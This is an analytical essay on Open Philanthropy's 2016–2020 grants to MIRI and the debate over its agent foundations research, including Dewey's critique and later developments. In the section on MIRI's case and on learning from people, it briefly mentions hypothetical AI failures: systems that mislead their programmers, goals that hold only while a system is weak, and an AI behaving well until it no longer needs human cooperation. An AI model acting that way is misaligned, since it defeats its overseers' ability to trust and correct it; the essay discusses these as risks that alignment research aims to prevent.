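Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. At the top of that range, it would probably have committed to two years, for a total of $3 million. It decided against that larger grant mainly because it had doubts about the agent foundations agenda.

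Open Philanthropy decided to give something partly because it was uncertain about its own assessment of the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and MIRI had been thinking about the risks for years when hardly anyone else was. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because the usual funders of science were unlikely to pay for it. The research might also improve, since MIRI had done technical research full time only since 2013, most of its researchers were fairly new, and the machine learning agenda had just begun. Open Philanthropy was unsure what to expect from that agenda, because MIRI might have less of an advantage in work closer to ordinary machine learning.

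Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the quality of the papers. The advisors and the staff who decided on the grant generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for describing the alignment problem early and in detail. MIRI had also helped other useful people and projects get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality. Open Philanthropy expected a grant to bring more people into safety research without drawing many away from the leading AI laboratories, where it guessed they could do more good. It also valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic and looked for ways standard methods could go wrong. Part of the money was meant to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had put into the review.

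Open Philanthropy also had reservations beyond the research. It thought that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk or afraid to be associated with it. MIRI had little contact with academia and, apart from Taylor, almost no practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year and meant the amount as a signal. It was close to what Open Philanthropy expected to give strong academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest. Open Philanthropy warned readers not to conclude that it valued MIRI's research as highly as those academics' work, because much of the case for the grant rested on MIRI's other effects.

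The grant would have done less good than it seemed to if it had led other donors to give less. MIRI had expected $1.6–2 million from them in 2016, but by late October it had received only about $1.02 million. Soares worried that donors were leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, and Lewis suspected that the critical review had discouraged them. But MIRI's tax return shows contributions of $2.28 million for the year. If that includes the whole grant, other donors gave about $1.78 million, which is within the range MIRI had expected.

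Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, since most of its questions would take longer than that to answer. It planned to reassess more thoroughly after two years. To keep its support then, MIRI would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case for agent foundations, impressive results on the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

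## Would solving these problems have made AI safer?

Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviewers mostly judged individual papers. In July 2017, Daniel Dewey asked how much MIRI's research would help if it succeeded. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey (2017) considered only highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the largest part of the 2014 agenda. He estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of it would significantly help people build aligned AI. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI's staff had already disputed parts of a draft, and Dewey thought it very likely that some of his judgements were mistaken. He published them without heavy revision so that more people could respond.

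### MIRI's case

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI's staff without a crisp statement of why they thought HRAD so important. The version he found most convincing, in wording by him and Karnofsky, goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems, people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions don't know what they are doing, so they will probably make many mistakes.
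3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe. To avoid one, they need to understand deeply what they are building, and the description is the place to start.

The argument relies on the idea that people with a general understanding of a system are better protected against problems they haven't thought of. It doesn't identify any particular accident that, for example, a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent. Dewey compared HRAD to basic science, where researchers often begin with a feeling that the existing explanations are unsatisfying. James Clerk Maxwell and Alan Turing worked this way and found important truths that would have been hard to predict. Basic science also helps engineers state what they can guarantee about a system and design better tests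 of it.

Soares replied in the comments that this was a decent summary, but changed step 3. He expected some design choices to look small at the time but make the resulting system extremely hard to align. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero rather than store its length at the beginning. A program that misses the zero continues into whatever comes next in memory, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes.

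Soares didn't think that an AGI had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought that a system with a serious design flaw most likely wouldn't work. It might also be misaligned in a way that its developers could easily see but couldn't fix in a reasonable time. This view makes the case for the research more plausible, because the case doesn't depend on minor slips causing disasters. It also gives experiments a larger role, since developers can learn from a failure they can see.

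Soares also put less weight on unforeseen problems than Dewey had. MIRI had specific kinds of failure in mind, such as a system that misleads its programmers, or one whose goal matches the intended goal only while the system is weak. It expected each piece of theory to help a little with many of these failures. Soares thought a way to point a system's reasoning at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise late in development.

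Dewey agreed with much of this argument despite his 10% estimate. He found theories such as AIXI and causal decision theory unsatisfying for the same reasons MIRI did. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced AI system unless they had some description of it that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

### Formal theories and real systems

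HRAD aims to produce what Dewey called complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning and are chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He had found no example of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. The obvious places to look for an example were AIXI and Solomonoff induction. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI's case needed much more than that.

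He gave two reasons why future theories might do no better. They might take too much computation to apply, and a faster approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. (Logical induction is already far too slow to run.) Their concepts might also be the wrong ones. For example, someone might show that a neural network learning to predict its inputs is approximating Solomonoff induction, and still learn nothing useful about how the network works or when it will fail.

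Soares accepted that there were few successes of the kind Dewey wanted. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He cited Turing's work on computation, Shannon's on information and the Bayesian theory of probability as better examples of useful theory. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and Soares hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in a similar way.

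Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, offered an example from software. When several processes share the same data, they may overwrite each other's changes or wait for each other forever. Programmers developed forms of *temporal logic* to state exactly what they want, for example that any process that requests a resource will eventually get it. The logic covers only part of a program, and not, say, its speed or appearance, but it helps programmers design and check that part.

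These replies partly answer Dewey by showing that formal theory can improve real systems, including where testing easily misses faults. But temporal logic and Bayesian probability helped engineers without giving a complete account of the systems they built, so the examples support a more modest programme than the one Dewey described.

Dewey also said that attempts to apply this kind of theory to existing AI systems would be most likely to change his mind. He suggested AlphaGo, which has to evaluate positions without working out every possible continuation. This is a kind of logical uncertainty, so HRAD might help explain how AlphaGo could fail.

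By 2026 there was still no clear success. That June, the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit set up that year to work on alignment theory with the help of AI, wrote that no existing nonprofit in the area had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. In *Agent foundations*, a researcher in the field explains that experiments are hard to do because powerful agents don't exist yet and creating one would be too dangerous to justify. The researcher doesn't think experiments on existing models would be useful either. If that is right, the lack of practical results is weaker evidence against HRAD, but outsiders also have no good way to check whether the research is working.

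### The lack of advocates

Dewey would have expected more AI researchers to support HRAD if it were very promising. He thought at least some outsiders would recognise good basic science even if its style was unfamiliar, and that researchers would be interested in work that applied to the systems they were building.

MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style might explain some of the indifference, but Dewey didn't think they explained enough of it. The 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had praised the theorem-prover paper. Researchers had also taken up other problems MIRI had proposed. Members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on corrigibility and how to specify values, and its founder, Stuart Russell, had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

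Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He based this view mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and partly on the lack of good objections. He blamed philosophers' indifference on social dynamics and poor communication, the explanation he had rejected for AI researchers.

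He justified the difference by saying that no comparable experts had examined HRAD as a contribution to AI and been convinced by it. His most important evidence on this point was probably the assessment of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors, the outsiders who knew HRAD best. The distinction is reasonable, but if a whole profession can overlook good work, the indifference of AI researchers in general is weak evidence, and the argument depends almost entirely on the advisors.

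One commenter objected that all four advisors leaned towards machine learning. Another replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. The first commenter then named several others who knew MIRI's work well, including Armstrong, Demski and Kosoy. Open Philanthropy could therefore have found more sympathetic experts, but people who had chosen to work on these problems would have had a bias of their own.

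Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now does agent foundations research, made a harsher criticism in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He accuses Dewey of deferring to the taste of people who did not yet take the risk from AGI seriously and who, he thinks, had shown poor judgement about AGI. One prominent researcher, Andrew Ng, had compared worrying about its dangers to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

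The criticism applies best to Dewey's views on field-building. He expected Open Philanthropy's safety funding to help mostly by increasing the number of experts who understood the risks, and he thought HRAD was bad at attracting them. The criticism doesn't apply to the advisors, who took both the risk and deep learning seriously.

### Learning to reason from people

Dewey's third doubt was that other research might make HRAD unnecessary. Most machine learning systems learn how to make decisions as a by-product of learning a task. Dewey was more hopeful about training the reasoning directly to match what people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Developers could also train the system to recognize unfamiliar situations and check with a person before acting.

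Dewey thought this would cope better with unexpected problems than a formal approach, which relies on researchers to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. People manage without a complete theory by using rules of thumb and sanity checks, and a system could learn those too. He relied heavily on Christiano, who argued that the system's understanding of people could be quite rough. Even a very poor model of what people want is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. A system that was roughly right would ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would help correct its remaining errors.

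If a lack of deeper theory turned out to be dangerous, Dewey expected some of the resulting failures to appear in earlier systems, while researchers still had time to respond. He made an exception for failures that occur only in very powerful systems, such as when an AI behaves well until it no longer needs people to cooperate. One commenter added that developers might get few warnings if AI improved very suddenly, which would strengthen the case for HRAD. Dewey replied that he would still rather aim for a corrigible system, and worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would add to the risk.

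Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought it was too early to call Christiano's approach more promising than MIRI's. It might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on his own.

Christiano agreed that his approach had received less scrutiny, but he was already writing code for it, which made it easier to criticise. He also thought MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. A neural network that does well in training may fail badly in a new situation, and he expected similar failures from Solomonoff's predictor and from logical inductors. He therefore thought researchers should focus on these shared problems before turning to decision theory or logical uncertainty.

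Dai also objected that a system whose overseer forbids dangerous techniques may fall behind rivals whose owners allow them. HRAD might avoid this by leading the whole field towards designs that people understand. Christiano wanted his systems to be competitive but didn't consider it a strict requirement, and another commenter thought neither approach was likely to solve the problem. The discussion left the objection unresolved.

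MIRI's staff were much more pessimistic than Dewey about Christiano's approach. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted a summary of the dispute by Christiano, who gave his approach roughly even odds of working and said MIRI thought it obviously wouldn't work. Dewey was about 75% confident that research of this general kind was more promising than HRAD. The two figures don't conflict, because Dewey had a wider range of methods in mind than Christiano did, and "more promising" is a weaker claim than "will work". Dewey conceded that his arguments were loose and that researchers had done very little work on the subject.

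Developers have since widely used human feedback. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. This supports Dewey's view that training on human data would be productive without HRAD, but it doesn't show that such training is enough for systems much more capable than people. It also only partly tests his proposal, because developers usually reward a model for its answers, while Dewey wanted people to approve its reasoning.

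### How Dewey reached 10%

Dewey gave four rough probabilities. The first and third appear with question marks in the headings of his post.

| Judgement | Dewey's probability |
| --- | --- |
| HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, if researchers did relatively little other alignment work | about 20% |
| Other research is more promising than HRAD | about 75% |
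| Mature HRAD would significantly help, given reasonable amounts of other alignment work | about 10% |

The 20% reflects Dewey's first two doubts. "Help" meant helping researchers build aligned systems around the time it first became possible to build any advanced AI. The 10%, which Dewey considered the figure that mattered for decisions, also reflects his third doubt.

The drop from 20% to 10% means that in about half the cases where HRAD would have helped, Dewey expected other research to make it unnecessary. Multiplying 20% by the 25% chance that other research was not more promising would have given 5%. His figure may be higher because the two questions are related. Dewey thought that parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for learning to reason from people, in which case HRAD would be useful because the other approach needed it.

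Both figures are conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, so they exclude the chance that MIRI would never get there or would get there too late. If HRAD had an even chance of maturing in time, the probability that it would both mature in time and help would be 5%.

Part of Dewey's 10% came from his respect for MIRI's staff, who were much more optimistic about HRAD than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth.

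A 10% chance was enough for Dewey to want someone to do the research. Few other funders were likely to support it, and MIRI could easily use more money, whereas most technical safety work also needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep making progress and to show whether HRAD was more important than it looked, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. One commenter thought that a 10% chance of being crucial to humanity's survival would justify putting every available person on the problem. That conclusion doesn't follow if those people have better things to do, as Dewey thought they did.

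### Four ways the research could help

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that people often defended HRAD for different reasons, and they distinguished four arguments for it.

| Case | What HRAD would provide | Defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights into AI safety | Dai |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of reasoning and agency, perhaps without an exact theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger, Demski |
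| Precise specification | A theory exact enough for people to build an advanced AI system that they understand | Demski, at least as a possibility |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will act | John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher |

Precise specification needs a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one advanced system will act, so that they can choose to build that system. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every advanced system, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands.

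The easiest argument to accept is that HRAD research could be incidentally useful. Dai, for example, argued that research on decision theory could reveal how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. But almost any serious AI research could be somewhat useful, so this argument doesn't show how many people should work on HRAD. The research might also do harm by helping people build more capable AI sooner, which was one reason Dai gave for stopping his own work on decision theory.

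MIRI's staff usually argued for deconfusion, meaning research that makes people less confused about alignment. Yudkowsky compared aligning AI without it to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus or discovered Newton's laws. In 2020, before taking up agent foundations, Ngo objected that other research, including experiments in machine learning, can also reduce confusion.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise for others to build much on them. Rice and Manheim use economics to illustrate the precision needed. A precise economic theory would lead step by step from individuals' preferences to markets and then to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, which may be useful for one question but can't support a further theory.

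The distinction between these cases helps explain why Dewey and Soares often seemed to be discussing different things. Dewey's first doubt was about complete formal descriptions, which matter for precise specification and prediction. Soares mostly defended improving understanding in general, which could be useful even if nobody completed the theory. Dewey's doubt is therefore a weaker objection to deconfusion than to specification or prediction, but the case for deconfusion is also harder to test, because nobody has said how much confusion researchers need to remove.

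The case for precise specification also assumes that an exact theory of good reasoning exists and that people can use it to build something. Christiano doubted the first assumption because he suspected that the details of good reasoning were messy, and Dewey doubted the second. Even if both are true, researchers have to finish the theory before somebody builds AGI another way. Neural networks are now so far ahead that this case is much less plausible than it was in 2017.

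Prediction is more likely to remain relevant, because the theory would apply to whatever kind of AI people built. Wentworth compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without calculating the path of every molecule. Such a theory would be extremely useful, but nothing MIRI had published by 2017 could predict what a given neural network would do. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this case, though Dewey and other critics sometimes seemed to attribute it to MIRI.

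Someone who thinks HRAD should be the top priority must accept at least one of the last three cases and also believe that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. Dewey could reject that conclusion and still want some people to work on HRAD. Rice and Manheim found wide agreement that the field should try several approaches. A passage quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong discussion of his post, applies the same reasoning to MIRI, whose research relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This is a good argument for continuing the research, but it does little to justify expanding it.

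### The debate in 2026

Ngo's is probably the best recent argument for agent foundations. Developers need confidence about how AI systems will behave in situations very different from any they have tested. A fix that works on today's models may stop working, but some scientific theories have held up far beyond the evidence that first supported them. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for such theories.

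In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo concedes that Christiano was right about how AI would develop, since researchers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Ngo thinks Christiano and MIRI both saw an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a different kind of AI, when it might also help people align neural networks built without it. If so, HRAD could still be useful even though advanced AI looks much like the systems of 2017, the case in which Dewey and the advisors had least hope for it. Ngo has an interest in the argument as a researcher in the field, but was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for the first five years of working in AI safety.

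One of the sharpest replies came from an early contributor to the field, who had supplied the main result for a paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. This commenter loves the subject but sees little connection between it and aligning the AI systems people are now developing. Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as neat as those in physics. Someone replied that motion and living things had also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. That history is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory of intelligence, but little reason to expect one soon.

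Even people who do the research see time as a problem. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat have joined an agent foundations team at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have not yet seen, and that AI developers need theory before they can do the same. But Gillen thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

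Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, is now funding this kind of work on a much larger scale. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, from August 2026, describes $108 million in basic funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant doesn't show that the funder has changed its mind about HRAD, because agent foundations is only one of several areas that interest Resolution. Resolution expects some of the ideas to be useful for existing language models, which is closer to what Dewey wanted than to the original plan of a complete theory.

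AI might also speed up the research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even unfinished theory is worth having, because AI systems may be able to continue it, and people can direct those systems better in areas people already partly understand. Gillen's team hopes to use AI in this way but doesn't know how much it will help. AI models were already settling well-known open problems in mathematics when Resolution launched. But much of agent foundations consists of looking for the right definitions, and Resolution's founders thought that choosing good definitions might be the hardest part of mathematics. They also thought that the models did not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

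## Why did Open Philanthropy give far more in 2017?

In October 2017, three months after Dewey published his doubts about HRAD, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 review, also investigated this grant. The money was for general support, and MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries. Although Open Philanthropy was still not convinced that the research was valuable, it now found a small chance of a very large benefit easier to defend, and it worried less about how a large grant would look.

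### The stated reasons

Open Philanthropy had held back in 2016 partly because it found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to judge. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase mainly to a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and the machine learning community in general considered the researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

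Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory based on one review like this. The review counted for more because Open Philanthropy already had other reasons to support MIRI, including MIRI's careful thinking about AI risk, distinctive perspective and long history in the area.

Open Philanthropy's other stated reason was that a large grant to MIRI had become less likely to look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. In 2016 it had made few grants for AI safety, but by October 2017 it had made several more. In July, for example, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, mostly for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-investigators. It had also committed $30 million to OpenAI.

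This partly removes an objection to a large grant, but it isn't a reason to make one. The objection remains in part because MIRI would now get about twice as much per year as the Montreal group. University laboratories have other sources of money, which may justify the difference, but anyone who took the size of a grant as a measure of esteem could still have misread this one.

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, because most of its technical advisors' opinions and arguments still supported scepticism. But it now found much better support for the claim that "MIRI's research has a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", taking into account how different the research was from other work on AI safety. It didn't put a number on "nontrivial" or quite say that the chance had gone up. Someone could put the chance at 5% both before and after reading the review, but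 have better grounds for the estimate afterwards.

### A small chance of a large benefit

A simple calculation shows how a funder can doubt a project and still pay for it. The numbers are only illustrative, since Open Philanthropy published none. Suppose that $3.75 million spent on other safety research would reliably produce 1 unit of benefit. MIRI's research would produce 100 units if it turned out to be extremely valuable, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected benefit of funding MIRI is

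100 × *p*,

which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 1%. A funder who raised *p* from 0.5% to 2% after a favourable review would see the expected benefit rise from 0.5 to 2 units. It should now make the grant, although it still thinks there is a 98% chance that the money will achieve nothing.

The difference between MIRI's research and other work also matters. Suppose mainstream methods have a 50% chance of making AI safe, and one more mainstream group would raise this to 51%. A group with an unrelated method might have only a 4% chance of success. But it would help in 4% of the half of cases where the mainstream fails, raising the total to 52%, so it would be the better group to fund despite being less promising.

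Taken alone, this reasoning could justify almost any grant if the claimed stakes were high enough. If success were worth 10,000 units instead of 100, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough to break even, and nobody can tell that chance from one in 100,000 in a field with hardly any track record.

Mainstream safety research might also have a 2% chance of producing 100 units, in which case MIRI has no advantage unless its work is harder to replace. Open Philanthropy's remark about how different MIRI's research was gives some reason to think it is. That is a good reason to keep one serious group working on an unusual approach, but a weaker reason to give any particular sum. Dewey had been ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow, but Open Philanthropy went further and based the October grant on a larger budget than MIRI had that year.

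### How much should one review count?

Most of the 17 reviews from the 2016 assessment were lukewarm or worse, but only two, by Christiano and Dewey, were about logical induction. The new enthusiastic review, though from a single reader, was therefore evidence about a result that the external reviewers had never seen. A group's best result also matters more than its average one if a funder is hoping for a rare breakthrough.

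The earlier reviews still carried full weight on the question of whether this kind of research would make AI safer. An excellent theorem about reasoning may have no use in alignment, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether the new reviewer had addressed that question.

How Open Philanthropy found the reviewer also matters. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an outstanding researcher has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic about an important result and a 10% chance if the result is unimportant. If a funder starts with a 10% probability that the result is important and asks one person, an enthusiastic answer should raise this to 25%. If it asks ten people and at least one is enthusiastic, the probability should rise only to about 14%, because ten people will often include an enthusiast even when the result is unimportant. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked,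 but it said it had previously found nobody like this, which suggests that it had been looking. The review was therefore probably weaker evidence than it would have been from a single reviewer chosen in advance.

### Critics and defenders

A few months after the award, a philosopher of science complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy had explained an earlier $500,000 grant at length but had given only a few paragraphs to one more than seven times as large. The critic had written to ask what criteria it used, and Open Philanthropy had replied that it relied largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name.

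The critic thought a panel should judge such grants, since a second reviewer may catch the first one's biases and blind spots. Open Philanthropy could also have invited competing proposals, split the money between two groups, or paid it in stages that depended on results. For comparison, the critic cited the European Research Council's starting grants of about €1.5 million, enough to pay a team of five for five years.

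Another complaint was about MIRI's publication record, because "Logical Induction" had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Another commenter pointed out that computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. Two papers connected with MIRI had appeared at a leading AI conference in 2016, and part of the logical induction work had appeared at a respectable one in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's defenders said that it had already made most of its case in 2016 and needed only to explain what had changed. They also doubted that a suitable panel existed, because most machine learning researchers were experts on what would work in the near future, not on the alignment of AGI. They said an open call might have led existing teams to relabel their current work, and that a funder looking for important ideas before others recognise them will sometimes look careless even when its decisions are good.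 The critic answered that new fields need standards too, and that Open Philanthropy could have published the reasoning without naming the reviewer.

The defenders had a good point about panels, which tend to favour work that most members like moderately over work that one member thinks is exceptional. Open Philanthropy had in effect used a panel in 2016. But the critic was right about the secrecy. The most important new evidence was private, so other donors could not tell whether the reviewer admired the mathematics, its relevance to AI safety, or both. It may take decades to find out whether a long shot has succeeded, and until then outsiders have to judge a grant mostly by the reasons for it.

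### The size of the grant

The 2017 grant was $1.25 million a year, 2.5 times the 2016 grant. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had considered giving $3 million over two years, or $1.5 million a year, but declined. The 2017 grant was larger than that in total but $250,000 a year smaller.

Open Philanthropy said it now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. The table compares one year's instalment with several measures of that budget. The spending estimate for 2017 and the plans for 2018 and 2019 come from MIRI's December fundraiser.

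| Measure of MIRI's budget | Amount | $1.25 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 spending, December estimate | $1.9 million | 66% |
| 2017 spending, tax return | $2.12 million | 59% |
| Conservative estimate for each year from 2018 to 2020 | $2.5 million | 50% |
| 2018 plan | $2.8 million | 45% |
| 2019 plan | $3.5 million | 36% |

According to MIRI, the size of the grant was based on a conservative estimate it had given Open Philanthropy of how much it could usefully spend in those years. Open Philanthropy offered half that amount, on the condition that MIRI raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's money, because a group that relies too heavily on one funder is fragile and may lose its independence. MIRI had little trouble meeting the condition, since other donors gave it about $4.6 million in 2017 alone. Open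 Philanthropy was also willing to consider giving more if MIRI found good uses for a larger budget and enough outside money to match.

### The conditions set in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew its grant to MIRI. But it also planned to reassess MIRI after two years, when it would look for a clearer case for agent foundations, results on the machine learning agenda or some other new benefit.

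Open Philanthropy made the larger award about a year before that reassessment was due, and committed to payments until 2019. The machine learning agenda had produced little by then. The favourable review made MIRI look technically stronger, but the advisors still doubted that the research was relevant. The review was also private, so it didn't make the case for funding easier for outsiders to check. By the 2016 conditions, the evidence for renewal was incomplete. Open Philanthropy had not promised to apply those conditions in 2017, but a three-year grant made them less important.

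### The grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work, then two larger grants for general support. Its grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 total about $14.8 million.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose and term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support, one year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support, three years |
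| 2018 | $150,000 | AI safety retraining |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support, two years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support, two years |

The 2019 grant was originally $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November. The 2019 grant was in addition to the 2017 grant, which still had one instalment left. MIRI (2019) calculated that Open Philanthropy's support would rise from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, not counting the November addition.

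A new committee set the size of both grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of its own staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations concerned. The members read material from each organisation and met to discuss it. They then voted separately on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes.

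Averaging gives a strong supporter more influence than a majority vote would. If five members wanted to give an organisation $0, $0, $1 million, $2 million and $12 million, the average would be $3 million, although only one of them wanted to give that much. Open Philanthropy chose the method partly to leave room for individual judgement.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it had struggled to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, and did not think it was providing as much oversight and vetting as it ideally would. It also believed other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. The committee partly met the critic's demand for more than one judge, but its members were still close to Open Philanthropy, and their task was to divide a budget rather than review research.

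Neither grant came with a new public argument for MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives basic pros and cons similar to those in earlier write-ups, and Open Philanthropy repeated this assessment in 2020. Neither write-up reports the deeper reassessment planned in 2016. The larger grants are therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had become more confident in agent foundations. MIRI's budget had also grown a lot, so a policy of paying about half would by itself have led to larger grants.

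MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, together with the last part of the 2019 grant, to provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. Good Ventures contributed $6,243,750, most of the 2020 grant (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*). Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to give the remaining $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and other funders supplied the money.

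Open Philanthropy seems to have made no grants to MIRI after 2020. As of May 2025, its pages on its support for MIRI listed none, and it had closed the committee in February 2022. MIRI may not have needed more money from it in those years. MIRI (2024) explained that it had held no fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy.

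In early 2026 MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the money given away by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. But MIRI named Moskovitz as the donor, not Coefficient Giving. MIRI (2025) had turned by then from technical research to warning people about the race to build superintelligent AI, so the gift is not evidence of what Moskovitz thought of the research that Open Philanthropy had funded in 2017.

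## How did the plans and forecasts of 2017 turn out?

MIRI came close to its hiring target for 2018 and 2019 and spent far more than it had planned. By the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in the research they most wanted the new staff for, and in 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. The sceptics were right that deep learning would advance quickly without MIRI's theories. It is much less clear whether they were also right about how to make such systems safe.

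### Hiring and spending

In December 2017, MIRI set out to add about ten research staff within two years. The research team had grown by two by November 2018 and by three by May 2019, when MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) gave six to eight as the most likely total increase. By the end of the two years, the team had grown by eight, and a ninth person was due to start in February 2020. According to MIRI (2019), the ninth would bring the team to 20, which implies that it had 11 members in December 2017.

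| | Plan, December 2017 | Outcome, MIRI's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research staff added by the end of 2019 | about 10 | 8 |
| Spending in 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million |
| Spending in 2019 | $3.5 million | about $6 million |

Over the two years, MIRI spent about 55% more than planned, but it could afford to. Contributions in 2018 came to just over $5.1 million, only 12% below the 2017 record, although the December fundraiser's total fell from $2.5 million to $946,981 (MIRI, 2018).

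About $300,000 of MIRI's extra spending in 2018 went on securing and renovating a larger office, and about $170,000 on nine research interns. MIRI also raised the pay of some staff who had been earning well below market rates. Much of the rest paid for a series of workshops for programmers, which became MIRI's main source of recruits. The workshops produced few hires at first. Of the people who attended the eight workshops in 2018, one had joined MIRI full time by May 2019 and four had taken internships, though MIRI believed that about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year.

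The 2017 plan implied a cost of about $140,000 for each extra researcher. Yearly spending actually rose by $3.9 million while the team grew by eight, or almost $490,000 per added person. That figure overstates the cost of a researcher, because the workshops also supplied people to other safety organisations and the office was partly a one-time expense. Even so, MIRI's growth clearly cost more than the plan implied.

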